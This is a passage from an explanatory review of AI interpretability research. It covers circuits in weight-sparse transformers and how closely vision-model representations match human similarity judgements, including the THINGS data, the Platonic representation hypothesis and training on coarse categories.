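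The method also mildly limits activations, to about one in four at each point. One part of the network, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone, stays dense. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

### Isolating a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, a variable name should be followed by ".add" if the variable holds a set and by "+=" if it holds a string.

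To find a circuit, they give every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node that is on. This produces the smallest circuit they can find with a task loss of 0.15, which means the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

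They measure a circuit's size by counting its edges, the non-zero weights that connect its nodes. This count is their main measure of interpretability, because they assume people can understand a network more easily if each behaviour depends on few connections.

### The circuit that closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The sparse model does this almost perfectly with 12 nodes and 9 edges, which work as follows:

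1. An early layer has two relevant neurons. One is positive for either kind of opening mark and so detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to decide where to look. At the last token its query, the number it compares with the signal at each earlier position, is always positive. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
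3. The head copies the second signal from the opening mark to the last position. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

This circuit still works when every other node is frozen at its average, and deleting it badly damages the model's performance on the task. Gao and colleagues also changed individual activations to check their descriptions. Their description of this circuit treats the query as constant, which is a slight simplification. Fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

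The two neurons and two attention channels central to the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of these four nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others do not.

### Sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss.

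Some of this difference could come from the way they count. A circuit in which ten nodes each connect to ten others has 100 edges. If each connects to only two, the circuit has 20 edges but just as many nodes to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found this pattern in image models that were made sparse only after training. Removing 70% or 90% of the weights left the circuits for recognising a class of object with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively. But the circuits contained 15.6–15.9% of all nodes, compared with 15.0% in the original model.

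Sparsity during training seems to do more than that. Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on two-layer language models in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks that required choosing the right pronoun. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas later pruning only removes weights from a computation already organised differently.

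### Whether the circuit is what the model uses

A small circuit that solves a task may not solve it the way the full model does. Drori tested this with a nonsense task in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", but with "when" if the name was a girl's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned any such rule. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

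Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it was not relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs, which differed only in their random settings, produced circuits that followed the second rule. Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full model.

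Part of the reason is that transformers rescale their activations between layers. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than before. Preventing this made the circuits larger, but they followed the right rule more often in only one of two models. Drori also set inactive nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The experiments therefore count against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as Drori acknowledges. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which an irrelevant node may take any value it has in the training data.

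Scoring circuits on correct answers can hide such problems in ordinary models too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined circuits that four other methods had found for a similar task with names. These circuits preserved at least 97% of the model's correct choices but reproduced only 11–42% of its errors.

### Easier to understand, but not necessarily as intended

A test that does not involve pruning supports the claim that sparse models are easier to understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, rules reliably passed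 for 15% of the non-zero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

A model with sparse weights may still lack the concepts its designers intended, as the circuit for closing lists shows. The model must end a flat list with one closing bracket and a nested list with two, so the intended abstraction is the depth of nesting. The circuit instead detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens then averages 0.2, but so does a flat list with one in five. If the nested list grows to 100 tokens with no more opening brackets, its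 average falls to 0.02.

Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that the full model would close long nested lists with one bracket, and that it would close a flat list with two when a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets. This is strong evidence that they had understood the circuit, because they predicted the whole model's behaviour on new inputs. The mistakes are also evidence that the model had learned a shortcut instead of the intended concept. Dense models of similar ability made mistakes on long lists too, so the limit on connections neither caused this shortcut nor prevented it.

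The signal for the type of quotation mark, by contrast, is just what a designer would want. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For a third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could give only a partial explanation. Their results are evidence that sparse circuits are easier to understand, at least for simple behaviours in small models, but not that sparse training makes a network learn the intended concepts. Sparse training does give designers a better chance of noticing when the network has learned something else.

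### Larger models

Making a model of a given size sparser gives it smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives it smaller circuits and better predictions. The wider model has more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer actual ones. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

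Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. The fastest circuits on graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they cannot be used for scattered non-zero weights. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

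Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger models. They warn that complex behaviours may need enormous circuits, which people could understand only with the help of other AI systems, if at all.

Limiting activations instead of weights may require a smaller increase in model size. Korznikov and colleagues needed layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when they cut the number of active neurons per layer from 64 to 8. A language model given a description of a neuron could predict which passages activate it, with 86.6% accuracy for neurons in the sparse model and 60.5% for those in a dense model with the same loss. This result also comes from a small model, with only five layers.

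### Links to dense models

Gao and colleagues connected the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with "bridges" to an already trained dense one. At each layer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. The training loss penalises inaccurate conversion. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other.

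An experimenter can then change a concept that people can identify in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. When Gao and colleagues changed the signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The evidence here is limited to these two interventions, both in a four-layer model.

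Without bridges, a sparse model may reveal little about how a dense one works. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers on the same short logical proofs. The dense and sparse circuits shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They seemed to share many attention heads, but much of this overlap disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally important heads at random.

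Other researchers start from the dense model instead of training a sparse one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a finished model further so that one behaviour depends on fewer connections. On a task with two possible answers, removing the resulting circuits cut the median accuracy from 99% to 52%, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 98%. But each connection typically interacted with about seven others, so even a small circuit can be hard to analyse piece by piece.

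*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense weight matrix *W* in a trained model with the product of two sparse matrices, *A* and *B*, chosen so that *AB* gives nearly the same outputs. Each unit between *A* and *B* connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. At equal accuracy, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from methods that train a separate replacement. The decomposition worked for single matrices in a model with 27 billion weights, and for all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small after some further training. The method is a way to inspect a network rather than a design criterion.

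## Similarity to human judgements, and whether scale supplies it

Sparse weights make a network easier to inspect, but inspecting it one circuit at a time is slow. A quicker check is to compare which things the network represents as similar with which things people consider similar. Designers can use this comparison to evaluate a network or as a criterion to train it on. The criterion would be unnecessary if large networks matched human judgements without being trained to.

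### The odd one out of three pictures

Psychologists often show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. The answer shows which two pictures a person finds most alike, and the person doesn't have to describe or rate them. The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million such answers, given by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, explain how to determine which of three pictures a network treats as the odd one out. They take the network's representation of each picture, which is a list of numbers, and compute the dot product of each pair of lists by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

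Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture. Suppose, for illustration, that a representation has only two numbers, one for background and texture and one for being a mammal:

- fox (2, 1)
- starfish (2, 0)
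- cat (0, 1)

The dot product is 4 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for starfish and cat. The distances between the points, 1, 2 and about 2.2, rank the pairs in the same order. The cat is the odd one out because the other two form the most similar pair. To turn the dot products into probabilities, the program divides the exponential of each by the sum of the three exponentials, which gives the cat a probability of *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰), or 94%.

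Halving the first number and doubling the second changes the fox to (1, 2), the starfish to (1, 0) and the cat to (0, 2). The dot products become 1, 4 and 0, and the starfish is now the odd one out with a probability of 94%. This adds no information, because the representation already recorded which animals were mammals but gave that fact too little weight. A linear probe for mammals would work equally well before and after the change, so the odd-one-out test measures something that probes do not.

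Guessing at random matches the human answer a third of the time. No model can reach 100% because people disagree, and the ceiling for THINGS is 66.7%.

Another common measure is representational similarity analysis. It lists the distances between all pairs of objects (about 1.7 million pairs for THINGS), once for the network and once for people, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

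### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

Their measure of similarity compares nearest neighbours. For each item, it finds the ten items with the most similar representations in each model, then calculates the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. The score is the average over all items. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. If a picture and its caption have two neighbours in common, that item scores 0.2.

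Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, although they had been trained only on text. The highest similarity scores, which measure the share of neighbours two models have in common, were about 0.16. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, two unrelated models would score only about 0.01 (10/1,023). Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

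They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. And among the solutions a large network can express, training tends to favour simple ones. Kumar and colleagues dispute this optimism because their networks drew a perfect skull with fractured representations. Zhang and colleagues' theorem supports the argument about tasks only if most tasks are simple functions of the intended concepts.

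Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At the optimum, the dot product of the representations of *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together. If dogs and leads appear together eight times as often as chance would predict, this is log 8, or about 2.1. Now suppose that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Pictures then occur together with the same probabilities as the matching sentences, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same dot products.

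Real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. They found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, as the argument predicts. Even in the ideal case, the argument determines only the dot products, so it leaves the representation's rotation undetermined, as LeJEPA's loss does.

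Huh and colleagues conclude that scale is sufficient for convergence, though not necessarily efficient. They say the argument applies only to systems that must do well at many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts.

Models could also become more like one another without becoming more like people. In the fox example, most vision models agree with one another but not with us.

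### Correcting the measure for model size

Some similarity measures rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

The first is width, the number of values in each representation. A popular measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), adds up the squared covariances between the values in one model and those in the other, and scales the result so that identical representations score 1. In a limited sample, unrelated values have small covariances by chance, and wider models have more of these covariances to add up. For two unrelated representations of *d* independent random values each, measured on *n* inputs, the score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for 200 values and 0.80 for 4,096. The effect is smaller in real networks, whose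 values are not independent, but width still raises the score.

The second reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 opportunities for a good match by chance, and deeper models give more.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with another picture's caption, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The corrected score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the original score *s* is below τ. For example, if *s* is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17.

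They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study's design. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (all inputs together) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (all inputs together) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

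The trend that Huh and colleagues emphasised, in shared neighbours, therefore remains after the correction. The number of neighbours two models share by chance depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the model, so there was little to correct. Measures of the overall arrangement lose most of their trend. Better models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

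This leaves a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle. It is weaker because two models with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbours, but two models with the same neighbours can arrange the groups differently. For instance, both might place dogs near dogs and fish near fish, while only one places dogs and fish together as animals.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the link between performance and similarity is limited to shared neighbours, and adds that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models have similar representations but rejects the further claim that these representations converge to reality. One of its objections is that the probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so representations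 cannot converge to it.

### Training data and objective against size

Studies that directly compare models with people give less support to the idea that scale makes models' judgements more human-like. An early one, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023), used odd-one-out judgements and found that training data and objective mattered more than model size. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* describes this as a common finding in studies that control for other factors.

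*A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* compares two versions of AlexNet, an early image network, one trained on the standard ImageNet pictures and the other on Ecoset, a collection meant to reflect what people encounter. For similarities between THINGS objects of different categories, the rank correlation with people was 0.02 after training on ImageNet and 0.23 after training on Ecoset. For objects within the same category, it was 0.32 with ImageNet and 0.47 with Ecoset. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2025 that networks trained on Ecoset matched people badly on a new set of judgements.

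They also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images and are far larger than the vision models in the study. The Gemini models matched human judgements about as closely as the better vision models did, or slightly more closely. Google has since replaced both, so the result doesn't show how the largest current models would do.

### Training on human similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues later trained networks on human similarity judgements. They did this in stages, because the THINGS answers cover so few pictures that a vision model fine-tuned directly on them quickly overfits and loses much of what it had learned.

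1. They took a strong vision model, froze it, and fitted a linear map plus a constant, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, so that the transformed representations predicted the human answers. A penalty kept *W* close to a simple rescaling, which preserves most of the model's existing neighbours. This is the teacher. It matched 61.7% of held-out human answers, not far below the ceiling of 66.7%.
2. They sorted the ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters by the teacher's representations. A program then drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher supplied a probability for each possible answer.
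3. They fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to give the same probabilities as the teacher. A second term in the loss penalised large changes to the student's weights.

For each triplet, the main loss is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for a pair, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. The loss is zero when the two agree on all three pairs. In the example with the fox, a student with the first representation and a teacher with the second would give a loss of about 2.7. The teacher had learned from estimates of how divided people were on each triplet, so the students also learned which answers were uncertain.

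Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on Levels, a data set of new judgements they collected from 473 people. Each triplet contains three very different things, three things of one kind, or two things of one kind and one of another.

| Triplets in Levels | Original models | After fine-tuning | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
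| Things of one kind | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The weakest original model was barely better than chance at comparing very different things, and fine-tuning helped most on these comparisons. A model can score above the level of agreement between people because of how the human figure is calculated. The preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) explains that this figure compares one person's answer with the majority answer of the others. A model that has learned from millions of answers can predict the majority better than a typical individual does.

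The fine-tuned models were also uncertain about the triplets that people found hard. For triplets of very different things, fine-tuning raised the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The loss trains models on something close to the odd-one-out task, so tests on other tasks are more informative. When a linear classifier had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set, in one case by a factor of 2.7. It also helped consistently when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that most models misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

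Changes in the models' representations suggest why. Before fine-tuning, one model represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits with the same colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented them as similar to other animals, which helps it classify animals when its only labelled example of one is a lizard.

These gains show that human similarity judgements can improve generalisation as well as imitation. But the student models learned from both a strong vision model and people, and the before-and-after comparisons on these tasks do not separate the two influences. Similarity to human judgements is also an informal criterion.

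### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (May 2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained image networks on ImageNet but replaced its 1,000 categories with between 2 and 64 very broad ones. The networks reached high similarity to people without training on any similarity judgements.

They obtained the broad categories from an existing network, such as AlexNet or CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. They computed the directions along which that network's representations of the pictures vary most, and split the pictures at the median along each direction. One, two or three splits give two, four or eight categories. With CLIP, the first split separates natural objects from manufactured ones. They then trained new networks from random weights to predict only these labels. Within each comparison,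 the networks differed only in the labels they were trained on.

Mehta and Bonner compared the results with the THINGS judgements and with brain recordings from eight people and two macaques. They used representational similarity analysis and chose which layer to compare using a separate set of pictures.

- Networks trained on as few as eight categories matched or exceeded the 1,000-category network in similarity to activity in higher visual areas of the brain.
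- They clearly exceeded it in similarity to human judgements. The network with eight categories from CLIP came closer to people than every pre-trained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3.
- For 82% of the 1,854 objects, the similarities to other objects were closer to the human ones in the eight-category network than in the 1,000-category network.
- Networks trained on broad categories with only 10,000 pictures matched human judgements better than a 1,000-category network trained on about a million.

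Three larger designs, including a vision transformer, showed the same pattern. The choice of categories does matter. When Mehta and Bonner split the pictures by raw pixels, which mainly reflects brightness and simple layout, the network's similarity to higher visual areas fell below that of an untrained network. With categories from WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary, a network needed at least 10 categories to match human judgements better than the 1,000-category network did, and 57 to match brain activity better.

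This is strong evidence against the idea that human-like similarity requires scale. It is less clear how much supervision the method saves. A label with eight possible values carries at most 3 bits, compared with about 10 bits for one of 1,000 categories. But Mehta and Bonner point out that this comparison leaves out the knowledge in the network that produced the labels, and CLIP learned from far more data than the new networks did. The labels from AlexNet are more informative, because AlexNet had learned only from ImageNet's own categories. These labels still produced networks closer to human judgements than the original categories did, so discarding fine distinctions seems to have helped.

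They also made eight categories by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model sorted the 1,000 category names and a person checked the results, which took only 3,000 yes-or-no decisions. The resulting network did as well as the 1,000-category one on brain activity and better on human judgements, though it fell slightly short of the one with labels from CLIP. The method still relied on someone having already assigned every picture to one of the 1,000 categories.

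The measure may also favour broad categories. If objects fall into eight groups of equal size, about seven-eighths of all pairs join objects from different groups. A network that separates the groups well can therefore score highly even if it arranges the objects within each group badly. The scores for single objects have the same weakness, because each object is compared with all the others. Testing these networks on Levels, which scores distinctions within one kind of thing separately, would help. Mehta and Bonner also did not test whether their networks learn new categories from few examples or cope with unfamiliar pictures. They acknowledge that recognising particular kinds of object requires further learning, and suggest training on broad categories first and finer ones later.

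### Similar distances and the use of a concept

The distances between a network's representations can match human similarity judgements even if the network doesn't use the concepts behind those judgements. In the fox example, rescaling the two numbers changed the odd one out from the cat to the starfish, but the next layer could undo the rescaling and leave every output the same, as in the networks of Braun and colleagues. A layer's odd-one-out score therefore measures how the layer arranges items, but only an intervention or a transfer test can show whether that arrangement affects the network's behaviour.

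Similar distances also don't determine what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If every cow in the data stands on grass, the same activations could represent a cow, a grassy scene, or either one. Comparing the distances with those in another model trained on similar pictures would not show which. The paper suggests analysing representations through the tasks they serve.

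Human similarity judgements also have limitations. THINGS and Levels combine the answers of many people. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) warn that combined judgements may not represent those of any one person. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that similarity judgements may vary between cultures, and that their models do not account for context. For example, a whale is more like a shark to someone drawing it and more like a cow to someone studying how it feeds its young, but the training data allow only one answer.

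### When a closer match does not help

Greater similarity to people may sometimes make a network worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths considered a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "Is it closer to *b* than to *c*?" If the student's own representation gives the opposite answer with probability ε, the number of answers the student needs is proportional to

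1/(1 − *H*(ε)), where *H*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

A student needs 1.9 times as many answers at ε = 0.1 as a student who always agrees with the teacher, about 8 times as many at ε = 0.3, and infinitely many at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.9 the ratio falls back to 1.9, because a student who knows that the answers are usually reversed can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at intermediate similarity.

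They compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The table gives the average accuracy of three groups of five models on unusual pictures.

| Pictures | Most similar to people | Closest to average | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that most models misclassify | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
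| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Learning from a few examples followed the same pattern. Across all the models, however, the relation was weak for these unusual pictures. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.24 with how far a model's similarity to people was from the average. When models learned from a single example, similarity to people explained about a fifth of the variation in accuracy on pictures of everyday objects, and less on clothing and handwritten digits.

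The experiment also does not confirm the explanation. The theory predicts the worst performance when model and people agree half the time, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured distance from the average model. Models that differ most from people probably rely on other useful features instead of reversing human judgements. The BEiT family of models had very low similarity to human judgements throughout but learned well from few examples. The data do support the conclusions that human-like similarity is not necessary for good generalisation and that a partial increase is not guaranteed to help.

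In some fields, human similarity judgements are the wrong target. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design, where a model should follow the laws of the system and people's intuitions are a poor guide. Planetary orbits may be another case, because people comparing pictures of orbits would probably group them by shape, which would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force. In the vault example, people would judge a flawless fake diamond and a real one to be nearly the same, so a network trained to match their judgements would learn to represent them almost identically.
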